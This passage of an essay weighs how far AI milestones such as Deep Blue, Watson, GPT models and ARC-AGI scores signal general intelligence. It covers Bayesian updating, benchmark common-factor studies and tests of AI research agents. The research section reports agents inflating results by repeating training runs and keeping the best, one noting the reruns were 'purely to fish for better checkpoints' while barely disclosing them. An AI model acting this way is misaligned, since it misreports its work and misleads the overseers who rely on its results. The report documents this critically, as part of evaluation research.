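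The remaining term, $D_{T,C}$, measures how far the final test differs from the training:

$$D_{T,C} = \frac{H(S \mid S_{\text{train}}, A_0)}{H(S)}$$

Here $H(S)$ is the length of the shortest program that does the task well enough. The top line is the length of the shortest program that could produce $S$ given the simplest solution to the training examples and the system as it was before training. In Chollet's example, a learner sees −0.75 labeled "false" and 0.15 labeled "true". The simplest rule is that positive numbers are true. That rule fails if the test includes −0.1 labeled "true". When the simplest training solution also works on the test, $D_{T,C}$ is close to zero and the task earns almost no credit.

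The formula explains what is wrong with two famous kinds of success. Deep Blue had a very large $K$ because its builders had programmed thousands of chess patterns into it. OpenAI Five, which beat top players at the video game Dota 2, had a very large $E$ because it had played the equivalent of 45,000 years of the game. But within days of OpenAI opening it to the public, players who weren't champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

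Nobody can use the formula to score Watson, though. No general procedure can find the shortest program that does something, so $H$ can be calculated only in special cases. Chollet doesn't claim that his definition is the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that everything people mean by intelligence comes down to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one sign of it, which is all a forecaster needs to assume.

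### The ARC-AGI tests in 2026

Chollet also designed a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of colored grids and has its own hidden rule, which turns the first grid in each pair into the second, perhaps by completing a symmetrical pattern or picking out the most common shape. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every square right. Chollet kept 200 of the original 1,000 puzzles private so that developers couldn't prepare for them. The puzzles rely on ideas he thought people have very early in life, such as objects, counting and simple geometry, rather than on language or facts.

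Chollet expected that a program that solved ARC as well as a person could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations, but he called this highly speculative. He wrote that if the puzzles could be solved by a shortcut, he might turn out to be wrong, as Allen Newell was when he hoped that progress in chess would lead to broad cognitive abilities.

Scores on the puzzles have risen quickly. ARC Prize (2024), which runs a yearly competition on them, reported that the best score on the first version rose from 33 to 55.5 percent during that year's contest. Scores on the harder second version, ARC-AGI-2, were low at first. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the next competition's technical report, gives a top score of 24 percent on the private puzzles. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that a year later the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25 percent and three other teams passed 85 percent.

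A third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026. It consists of small turn-based games with no instructions, so players have to work out the controls and the goal by experiment. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* notes that people can solve all of them. In May, two leading models still scored below 1 percent, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*.

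| Reported | Model | Standard setup | With saved reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 | Below 1% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent on the two-dimensional puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, after solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called the score "scandalous". The test was part of the problem, though the result looked like a clear example of performance without competence. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*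 (2026) reports that when the company let the model retain its earlier reasoning and condense long histories, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

The standard setup is useful for comparing companies' models under the same conditions. The scores with saved reasoning seem more relevant to whether a model can learn an unfamiliar game, since human players don't lose their train of thought between moves. Observers who took the 7.8 percent at face value inferred a general weakness from one poor performance, which is the reverse of the mistake Brooks describes.

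GPT-6 Astra also learned the games efficiently. ARC Prize found that it needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels, and that it wrote itself a compact set of logical rules for each game. This is close to what Chollet wanted to measure, but counting actions covers only half of the denominator in his fraction, the experience within the game. It leaves out what the model already knew, which included an enormous amount of human writing and possibly practice on similar games. The human testers brought a lifetime of experience too, and nobody knows how to measure both kinds of prior knowledge on one scale.

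*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the tests, found that systems with similar accuracy differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the more basic objection that the tests may measure aptitude for one kind of abstract puzzle. The games in ARC-AGI-3 partly address this objection because they also require exploration and planning, but they are still small, self-contained worlds with designed solutions.

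The organizers don't treat a perfect score as proof of general intelligence. They describe the series as a way to measure the remaining gap between AI and people. According to Faisal, they plan a fourth version for early 2027, about inventing new ideas. A model that fails one of these tests under fair conditions clearly lacks something most people have, but a model that passes may still lack something the test doesn't cover.

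### How much a milestone should change a forecast

Probability theory can turn the first-step argument into a question of degree. Let $G$ be the hypothesis that the approach behind a system leads to general ability if people keep developing it, and let $M$ be the milestone. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives

$$\frac{P(G \mid M)}{P(\text{not } G \mid M)} = \frac{P(G)}{P(\text{not } G)} \times \frac{P(M \mid G)}{P(M \mid \text{not } G)}$$

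The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is the probability of the milestone if the approach leads to general ability, divided by its probability if the approach doesn't. People impressed by a demonstration tend to think only about the top of this fraction. They reason that a machine on its way to general intelligence would be able to do what they saw, and forget to ask how easily a machine that isn't could do it too.

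Suppose an observer gives $G$ a probability of 0.2 before the event and thinks the milestone has a 0.9 chance of happening if $G$ is true. The numbers here are illustrative, not estimates for any real system. If a special-purpose route would succeed 60 percent of the time, then

$$P(G \mid M) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.2}{0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.18}{0.66} \approx 0.27$$

If a special-purpose route would succeed only 5 percent of the time, the same milestone raises the probability to 0.82.

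| Chance that a special-purpose route succeeds | Likelihood ratio | Probability of $G$ afterward |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 0.20 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 0.27 |
| 20% | 4.5 | 0.53 |
| 5% | 18 | 0.82 |

Deep Blue belongs in the top row. Anyone convinced by Kurzweil's chess forecast in 1990 already expected a special-purpose machine to win, with or without progress toward general intelligence, so they could learn almost nothing about $G$ from the win. For Watson, 60 percent seems a fair guess, since IBM's group had expected to succeed within a few years.

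In the 60 percent case, a failure would have been more informative than the win. It would have cut the probability of $G$ from 0.20 to about 0.06, because a general approach was assumed to succeed nine times out of ten.

That 0.9 may be too high for a young technology, however. In its early years, a general approach often does worse than a specialized one that engineers have tuned for the task. No neural network of 2011 could have come close to Watson at *Jeopardy!*, although neural networks turned out to be a much more general approach. If a general approach has only a 30 percent chance of reaching the milestone this early, and a special-purpose one has a 60 percent chance, then success is mild evidence that the builders used a special-purpose approach, and it lowers the probability of $G$ to 0.11.

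Several weak milestones can add up to strong evidence, but only if they are independent. About seven independent successes, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would match a single success with a ratio of 18. Wins at chess, checkers and another board game wouldn't count as three independent successes, since the same kind of search program can play them all.

The bottom of the fraction is usually guesswork, but for ARC-AGI people have built narrow systems to see how far they get. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program with no neural network that scores 13.33 percent on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, for far less than a cent each. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small network, trained from scratch in an hour and a half, that scored 44 percent on ARC-AGI-1 but only 7 percent on ARC-AGI-2.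 Faisal mentions another small model, also trained from scratch, that reached 35.69 percent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2.

That last score is well above the 24 percent that won the 2025 competition, though the comparison is rough because the puzzle sets differ. A score in that range is therefore little evidence of general ability. Chen's 91.25 percent is much harder to explain by a narrow method, though specialized engineering still contributed to results near the top of the rankings. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, built an entry around an open general-purpose model and scored 87.22 percent on the public leaderboard. The entry uses one set of agents to write and test programs for each puzzle and another component to revise their answers, and the model had to be compressed to fit the contest's hardware. Frieder credits the result to the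 combination of many such choices rather than any single one.

### Does the argument prove too much?

The likelihood ratio supports one reply to Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus, which is that an early success is evidence for $G$ whenever it is more probable under $G$ than without it. An observer who raises the probability of $G$ from 0.20 to 0.27 therefore commits no fallacy, but it would be a mistake to raise it to 0.82 without asking how else the machine could have succeeded.

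Another reply is that the argument would have ruled out every technology that ever worked. In 1926 the American engineer Robert Goddard launched the first liquid-fueled rocket, which rose only 41 feet. A sceptic could have made the monkey joke about it, but rockets using the same principle took people to the moon 43 years later.

The reply shows that some first steps are real, but it doesn't show how to recognize one. The height Goddard's rocket reached would not have helped, since a monkey could have climbed higher. But Goddard had a theory that let him say what was missing and roughly how much of it he needed. Physicists knew that a rocket works in a vacuum, and an equation gave the speed it could reach from its exhaust speed and the share of its weight that was fuel. Nobody has an equation like this for general intelligence. Kurzweil's estimates of the brain's computing power are an attempt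 at one, but they vary by a factor of thousands and leave open what program to run.

So the first-step argument is best read as showing that we need an independent reason to think the path leads to the goal. Dreyfus sometimes went further, writing in 2012 that there was no reason to think researchers were making progress toward AI, or that AI was even possible. That doesn't follow, because a bad argument for a conclusion is not evidence against it. Later that year, a neural network called AlexNet won a major image recognition contest by a wide margin, and much of the field soon switched to its approach.

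### Dreyfus in 1965

Dreyfus first made his case in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation. He wrote that programs quickly succeeded at simple tasks and then stalled on harder ones. He thought people rely on abilities that programmers couldn't write down as rules, such as tolerating ambiguity and noticing what matters in a situation without checking every detail.

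He was right about much of this, and he predicted the next 20 years better than the people he criticized. Mitchell quotes Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, who said in 1960 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do "within twenty years". Instead, governments on both sides of the Atlantic cut funding for AI in the 1970s after disappointing reviews. The expert systems of the 1980s, which applied rules collected from human specialists, failed in unfamiliar situations because the specialists had relied on common sense that they never thought to mention.

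But Dreyfus also wrongly suggested that work on digital computers was already close to its limit. In 1967 he lost a game of chess to Mac Hack, a program written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Chess programs kept improving for another 30 years by essentially the method he had thought was running out. Language took longer, and the solution was partly the kind he would have expected, since models such as GPT-4 don't depend on written rules. These models correctly interpret Bar-Hillel's sentence about the box in the pen, but they run on digital computers, which Dreyfus had thought unsuited to the job.

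Dreyfus made a mistake similar to the one he criticized in Simon. Simon had assumed from early success that progress would continue all the way to the goal, and Dreyfus assumed from early difficulty that it would soon stop. Both extrapolated from a short record.

### When the system is already general-purpose

Mitchell's three examples of supposed first steps have also turned out differently from one another. Deep Blue's methods led to better chess programs, and Watson's methods led to a few products. GPT-3's methods led to GPT-4 and its successors, which can write software, pass professional exams and prove theorems. It now looks reasonable to call GPT-3 a step toward general intelligence, though its successors may still fall short of it.

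Observers in 2020 did have a reason to treat GPT-3 differently. Its builders had trained it to predict text, yet it could translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic after seeing a few examples in the user's request. For a general-purpose model, $P(M \mid \text{not } G)$ is the chance that the model could succeed without any broad ability, rather than the chance that engineers could build a machine for the task. The model could succeed this way either because its training data contained something very similar or because its developers had trained it for that kind of test.

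This chance depends on the task. It is small for a new problem that nobody has published. For a well-known exam it may be close to one, since the model has probably read thousands of similar questions with their answers. ARC-AGI is somewhere in between, because the hidden puzzles are new but the format is public, and a company can produce as many similar practice puzzles as it wants. *ARC Prize 2025* warned that the reasoning of leading models was still tied to what their training had covered, which lets a model benefit from familiarity even when it has never seen the exact puzzle. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) attributed that year's gains on ARC-AGI-2 largely to work aimed at the test.

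The same doubt applies to the rise from below 1 percent to 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3 between May and September 2026. Better general reasoning, keeping reasoning from one move to the next, and practice on similar games could all have contributed, and the scores alone don't show how much each did. GPT-6 Astra's success is still much stronger evidence of general ability than Watson's was, because the same model also does many jobs unrelated to puzzles.

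Observers also have less need to infer such a model's abilities from one success. In 2011, people had to guess from Watson's quiz performance what its technology might do elsewhere. Anyone with access to GPT-6 Astra can give it a different task and look at the result, and researchers who do this with many models and tasks can measure how well success at one task predicts success at another.

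## How far ability at one task has predicted ability at others

Language models that do well on one test usually do well on others too. Since 2023, several groups have measured this tendency using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. In their data, a single number for each model accounts for half to nine-tenths of the variation in scores. Nobody had evidence like this in 2011. This evidence is a good guide to performance on tasks that resemble the tests, but a much poorer guide to performance on open-ended work such as research.

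### Measuring a common factor

The calculation starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each test. This small one uses made-up scores:

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 | 35 |
| B | 40 | 20 | 55 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| D | 80 | 70 | 80 |

Models that score high in one column generally score high in the others, although model B is worse than model A at coding. A correlation measures how closely two columns agree, from −1 (opposite) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (perfect agreement). The correlation is 0.87 between mathematics and coding, 0.90 between mathematics and science, and 0.64 between coding and science.

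Principal component analysis combines the columns into one score per model that keeps as much of the variation as possible. It first puts the columns on a common scale, by subtracting each column's average and dividing by its standard deviation. If $z_{mj}$ is the adjusted score of model $m$ on test $j$, the combined score is

$$s_m = \sum_j w_j z_{mj}, \qquad \sum_j w_j^2 = 1$$

where the weights $w_j$ are the ones that make $s_m$ vary as much as possible from model to model. For the table above, they come out at 0.61 for mathematics, 0.55 for coding and 0.56 for science, so the combined score is close to a plain average. This first component accounts for 87 percent of the variation. A second component, roughly coding minus science, accounts for most of the rest.

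If every pair of $n$ tests has about the same correlation $r$, the first component's share of the variation is

$$\frac{1 + (n-1)\,r}{n}$$

The average correlation in the table is 0.80, which again gives 87 percent. Such a share means little without the number of tests. By the same formula, the first component would account for a third of the variation in three completely unrelated tests, but only about 3 percent in 30 unrelated tests.

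Factor analysis models only the variation in scores that different tests have in common. Psychologists developed it to study human intelligence after noticing that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others.

### Half to nine-tenths of the variation

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) applied factor analysis, the method psychologists use on human test scores, to 591 models and found a general factor that explained 66 percent of the variance. The figure is typically 40 to 50 percent in human samples. Ilić and Gignac suggested that the difference might arise because language models don't get tired or lose concentration during a test, and because the tests in their sample were fairly similar. They declined to call the factor artificial general intelligence, because they would expect such intelligence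 to include spatial as well as verbal abilities.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto's *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) applied principal component analysis to the scores of 77 models on eight tests, covering knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and languages other than English. The first component explained nearly 80 percent of the variance in scores, and the first three together explained about 97 percent. The second component mostly reflected mathematics and programming, and the third mostly programming.

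Two studies found that a single factor explained most of the variance in models' benchmark scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75 percent across 156 models and ten widely used benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports the highest figure, 90 percent, but from only 19 models and five benchmarks.

The research group Epoch AI used a larger and more varied collection of tests in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, and the first component captured a smaller share of the variance, about half. Its weights are all positive and fairly similar. Among the tests with the largest weights, they range from 0.30 for a set of hard science questions to 0.19 for the most difficult mathematics problems.

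| Study | What it compared | Share of the first component or factor |
|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models | 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 models, 8 tests | Nearly 80% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 tests | 75% |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 models, 5 tests | 90% |
| Epoch AI | Models with at least 8 scores, tests created since 2023 | About 50% |

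The shares are not strictly comparable, because the studies used different tests and two slightly different methods. Ruan and colleagues also mention an analysis of another collection of tests in which it took three factors, rather than one, to account for 82 percent of the variation.

Correlations between pairs of tests are perhaps more useful to a forecaster than the overall share. Epoch AI compared how benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs of the same type, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs of different types. So a model's rank in mathematics predicts its rank in coding nearly as well as another coding test does. But a correlation of 0.73 means that one ranking accounts for only about half the variation in another (0.73² ≈ 0.53).

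The correlations also make each new result less informative. If ten benchmarks largely measure the same thing, as the study of 156 models concluded, a model's records on all ten are much less than ten separate pieces of evidence.

Epoch AI makes use of the overlap in its capability index, which merges many benchmarks into a single scale. Epoch AI uses 41 of them and works out their relative difficulty from models that have taken more than one. The expected score on a given benchmark then follows an S-shaped curve:

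$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}}$$

Here $C$ is the model's index value, $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $a$ is how steeply scores rise around that difficulty. A model whose index value equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. Someone who knows $C$ from older tests can therefore predict a score on a test the model has never taken, as long as other models have taken it.

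### Predicting agents from simpler tests

Ruan and colleagues tested whether the common components could predict something new. They described each model by its scores on the first three components, collected in a vector $S_m$, and fitted a similar S-shaped curve for each new task:

$$\text{accuracy}_m \approx \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta^{\top} S_m + \alpha)}}$$

$\beta$ represents how much each component matters for the task, and $\alpha$ represents how hard the task is. The curve was fitted only to the results of weaker models, and its predictions were then compared with the results of stronger ones.

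Earlier researchers had called some of the tasks, such as unscrambling words and multiplying two-digit numbers, "emergent" because small models failed at them and large ones seemed to succeed suddenly. An S-shaped curve is nearly flat at first and then climbs fast, so steady improvement in the underlying ability can look like a jump. With enough models to fill in the curve, Ruan and colleagues could often use results from models that were barely better than guessing to predict where the climb would come. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that such predictions are more accurate than those based on a model's size or the computing used to train it.

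"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" published its fitted curves in May 2024, before the next generation of models came out. By September there were 20 new models to test them on, including Llama 3.1 405B, one of the most capable open models at the time, and the curves still predicted the results well.

Ruan and colleagues' most relevant experiment for trend-spotters used two collections of agent tasks. They set aside the best-performing tenth of the models on each collection, then used the weaker models' results and scores on simpler tests to predict how those top models would do. The predictions for GPT-4 were accurate on both collections. Programming skill mattered a great deal, even though many of the tasks weren't programming tests. The experiment did predict one kind of ability from another, but the sample was tiny. The models set aside were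 GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one collection, and only GPT-4 on the other.

### No second column for Deep Blue

A table like this could not have been made for the famous special-purpose machines. Deep Blue would have a score for chess and blanks everywhere else. Measuring a correlation between two tasks requires several systems that have attempted both, and in 1997 people were the only chess players who could do anything else. Observers who inferred general ability from Deep Blue's win were relying on a correlation found in people.

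Watson is a partial exception, because IBM's team also tested its design on the TREC questions and saw progress on both those and the quiz clues. No one could measure much more than that, and two sets of short factual questions are much more alike than mathematics and programming are.

### Why scores rise together

A strong common factor can arise in two ways, which Epoch AI calls the "deep" and "contingent" worlds. In a deep world, a single underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, so improving it improves results on all of them. In a contingent world, the abilities are separate, but customers want them all and developers work on them all at once. Benchmark scores would look almost the same in both worlds.

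In the deep world, success at a new task is a sign that many untested tasks are within reach. In the contingent world, it mostly shows what the developer paid for, and progress on other tasks depends on someone paying for those too. That progress could still be fast and broad, because the companies have a lot of money.

Epoch AI found a little evidence for the contingent world in its second component. Models that scored high on it were good at completing tasks on a computer but relatively weak at vision and the hardest mathematics. The five highest scorers were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness". Anthropic had focused on coding and agents, and its models didn't automatically become exceptional at mathematics. However, the second component was only borderline significant, so this is at most a hint.

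The same specialization showed up a few model generations later. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the Epoch index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On a version of the index for software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. Anyone who used the overall index to choose a model for a programming job would have picked the one that scored lower on software engineering.

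Rankings at the top are hard to predict because the leading models are so close together. Epoch AI warns that its correlations depend heavily on the range of models. On one measure the models run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test will put those two in the same order. A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose each test score is the sum of general ability, with variance $V$ across models, and something peculiar to the test, with variance $U$. The correlation between two tests is then

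$$r = \frac{V}{V + U}$$

A correlation of 0.73 means that $V$ is 2.7 times $U$. If a forecaster compares only recent models, whose general ability is half as spread out, $V$ falls to a quarter and the correlation drops to 0.40. The common factor therefore predicts what models will do in two years much better than it predicts which of today's leading models will do best at a particular task.

Similar training data may also inflate the correlations. Most language models are trained on much of the same material from the internet, so they tend to learn the same subjects together. The correlations also cover only the tasks that people choose to include in benchmarks. These must be tasks that a language model can attempt, usually as text, with answers that someone can score easily, which excludes carrying a tray or calming an angry customer in person.

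Developers also tune their models to well-known benchmarks, by training on similar problems or choosing the version with the best scores. If they do this for all the popular tests, scores rise on all of them and the common factor looks stronger, even though performance elsewhere may not have changed. Noise in the scores, by contrast, makes related tests look less related than they are. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a study of more than 4,000 models from one public leaderboard, points to substantial measurement noise in the total scores used to rank models.

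One way to tell the two worlds apart would be to test models on something unusual that their developers had not prepared for. Epoch AI proposed this but noted that outsiders can't be sure what counts as unusual, because they don't know what was in the training data. Its board-game test comes fairly close. An agent plays the cooperative card game Earthborne Rangers ten times and has to learn from its own notes. Epoch AI found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all finished far below an expert player, who completed 20 of 21 objectives. A detailed strategy guide that practically gave them the answers added only 2 to 3.5 objectives. These models do well on ordinary benchmarks, but they learned little from practice in this game.

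Newer models have since improved at learning from practice. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first to get substantially better over the ten games. An ability that had lagged behind the common factor seems to have caught up within months. The scores can't show whether it improved along with general progress or because developers worked on it.

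A model's rank on an index also doesn't show whether it is good enough for a job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### Goertzel's four challenges

In his 2011 article on Watson, Goertzel named four achievements he considered much closer to general intelligence than winning a quiz. He thought architectures like Watson's would never achieve any of them. The list is a useful check because he wrote it long before anyone could tune a language model to it.

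| Challenge | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Hold a wide-ranging conversation for an hour or two | Met |
| Get through third grade in a robot body | Unmet |
| Earn a degree online | Partly met |
| Carry out a self-directed scientific project and write the paper | Partly met |

General-purpose models now routinely hold long conversations. Two hours of talk at 150 words a minute comes to 18,000 words, which a current model can take into account all at once, and the user can move from a recipe to a lease to a dead relative without confusing it. Passing for a human for that long is harder, and the Turing-test experiments that models have passed lasted only five minutes. But if Goertzel's challenge is to hold a conversation, not to pass for a human, models have met it.

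Attending third grade in a robot body is the clearest case where ability at one task has failed to predict ability at others. The schoolwork would not be an obstacle, since leading models later solved almost all the grade-school math word problems in one of the tests Ruan and colleagues used. The difficulty is everything else a child does at school, such as finding the right room, cutting out a paper shape and sharing a table with classmates who grab things. No robot is publicly known to have done this for a school year. The common factor gives little reason to expect one to do so soon, because none of the tests behind it requires a body. Even among tests on a screen, Epoch AI's second component put understanding video at the opposite end from operating a computer, so skill at one did not guarantee skill at the other.

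The evidence that an AI could earn an online degree is mixed. Models do very well on exam questions from a wide range of college subjects and on graduate-level science questions, and both kinds of test have a large weight in the common factor. The agent that published an iPhone app showed that an AI can deal with forms, accounts and an official review. But a degree takes dozens of courses, long projects and attention to instructions, and in six-day experiments, agents ignored strict page limits and rules about how to spend their time. A student who did that would lose marks but might well still graduate. A complete test would need a university willing to enroll a program openly and let it work without a person choosing its courses or fixing its mistakes. Until somebody runs that test, "partly met" seems fair, though the remaining gap may be small.

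AI systems have already written papers that passed peer review. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists two from 2025. Sakana's AI Scientist-v2 generated three papers for a workshop at a major machine-learning conference. The reviewers did not know which papers came from an AI. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the system's makers then withdrew it, as they had agreed in advance. The company Intology reported that its system Zochi had a paper accepted for the main proceedings of a leading conference on language processing, although people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

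This comes close to meeting the literal terms of the challenge, but Kirgis and colleagues argue that peer review at AI conferences is a poor measure of research ability. In 2014 and 2021, the NeurIPS conference had two separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round of review. A company can also submit many generated papers and announce only those accepted.

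AI has produced far more impressive results in mathematics, but people have usually chosen the problems. Goertzel asked for a self-directed project, which includes finding a question worth asking and noticing when an approach isn't working. There is much weaker evidence that AI can do these things.

Goertzel's claim about architecture has held up so far. The systems that came closest to his challenges are language models, whose design is quite different from Watson's. But his "never" is not fully confirmed, because nobody spent another ten years developing Watson's design.

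### AI research as a test of transfer

AI research draws on many skills that models score well on, including programming, mathematics and reading technical papers. If those skills carried over completely, the leading models would be excellent researchers. They are good researchers when a computer can score the result. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for ways to train models out of ten kinds of bad behavior, such as deception and flattery, that public benchmarks already measure. The best methods the agents found reduced all ten significantly.

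*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder task set by Epoch AI. Each agent had to invent a new way to improve a trained model and beat a strong existing method. The standard for comparison was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent technique by human researchers in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access. Each got 3,000 hours of GPU time.

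GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain. The figure would be 35 percent on a generous count, but its method made training much slower, and it seems to have copied the useful part from earlier work. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best. Because scores vary by chance between runs, the best of ten will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, even if the method has no effect. Fable 5 described the reruns in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and barely mentioned them in its final write-up.

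Two newer models did better, but they had probably read the SDPO paper during training. GPT-6 Astra, which searched the code it was given for "SDPO", got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but gave up after some bad results. Neither matched the original, so even with the right idea, they had difficulty carrying it out well.

Kirgis and colleagues tested an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 on whole research projects. They gave it the main questions from two unpublished papers, six days, $3,000 for use of the model, and further money for experiments. The people who wrote the original papers graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions and gave them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

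The agents did all the programming without help, and some of the directions they proposed closely resembled those the human researchers had taken. But they tested these good ideas on small or artificial data sets and dropped them after negative results. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and both finished with more than half the model budget unspent. Their own automated reviews repeatedly pointed out serious problems, many of which the human reviewers later raised too, but the agents mostly added caveats to the text in response. A second agent, built on GPT-5.6 Sol, made nearly all the same mistakes.

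Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay on the results, members of the team acknowledge that they are known for a particular view of how fast AI will advance. They published the reviews and brought in collaborators who disagreed with that view. The low scores, unspent money and broken page limits are hard to explain by bias alone.

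The essay also explains why a single weak ability can matter so much. If agents speed up a share $a$ of the work by a factor $k$, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-a) + a/k}$$

If AI systems do 80 percent of a project's work a hundred times faster and people do the rest at the old speed, the project still takes about a fifth of the original time. A common factor averages over abilities, so it can easily hide the one that limits the project's speed.

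Ability at general agent tasks may not predict ability to choose what to work on. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better of two AI safety research proposals and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 percent of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77 percent for another human. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were close to 50 percent, the score for guessing, although both were among the best models on general tests of agents.

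With only 92 pairs, the score from random guessing has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so Fable 5 was barely distinguishable from chance, and the test can't reliably rank the models. People found the task difficult too. The researchers agreed with one another only 53 percent of the time before discussing the proposals, and the 77 percent applies to pairs selected because the judges were confident and their scores were far apart. Still, the common factor would have predicted that models as strong as Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would do clearly better than chance, and they did not.

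Other tests of research judgment give conflicting results about where models are weak. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI proposals with the papers that researchers went on to publish in 2026. The proposals covered much the same tasks and methods as the papers but rarely the same concrete approaches, and expert reviewers thought the proposals less likely to succeed. In political science, by contrast, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those in a leading scholar's published work but mostly failed to choose better questions. Hall and Myers also mention claims from broader analyses that AI's ability to direct its own research now exceeds a human expert baseline.

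These results may conflict because the fields and the scoring differ, or because "research taste" covers several abilities that don't improve together. They are also recent, and another generation of models could change them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the abilities AI research depends on were improving fast and becoming harder to measure. For now, a forecaster who wants to know whether a model can run a research project should give it one and have experts read the resulting paper.

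## From a public demonstration to dependable use

A machine can do a job well once and still be years away from doing it every day for people who rely on it. In 2011 Kurzweil cited Watson and Google's driverless cars as signs of the same trend. Driverless taxis took about ten more years to reach the public, and IBM eventually sold most of its Watson health business.

### Watson in medicine

IBM chose medicine as Watson's first big market, and its executives talked of having a physician's assistant ready in as little as 18 months. By June 2015, when IEEE Spectrum published *IBM's Dr. Watson Will See You...Someday*, the Cleveland Clinic, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, MD Anderson Cancer Center and the insurer WellPoint had each spent about three years developing a version of Watson with IBM.

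The version of Watson that won the quiz show was no use to a doctor. People wanted to ask it what was wrong with a patient whose medical record ran to hundreds of pages, but Mike Barborak, one of Watson's software engineers, said that this "wasn't a good question for Watson to answer". Watson would have had to read electronic medical records instead of short, clean clues. The records were full of errors, and hospitals had set them up more for administration than for patient care. A doctor at the Cleveland Clinic, who had a separate project just to get Watson to condense the records into something usable, said that it was "not there yet".

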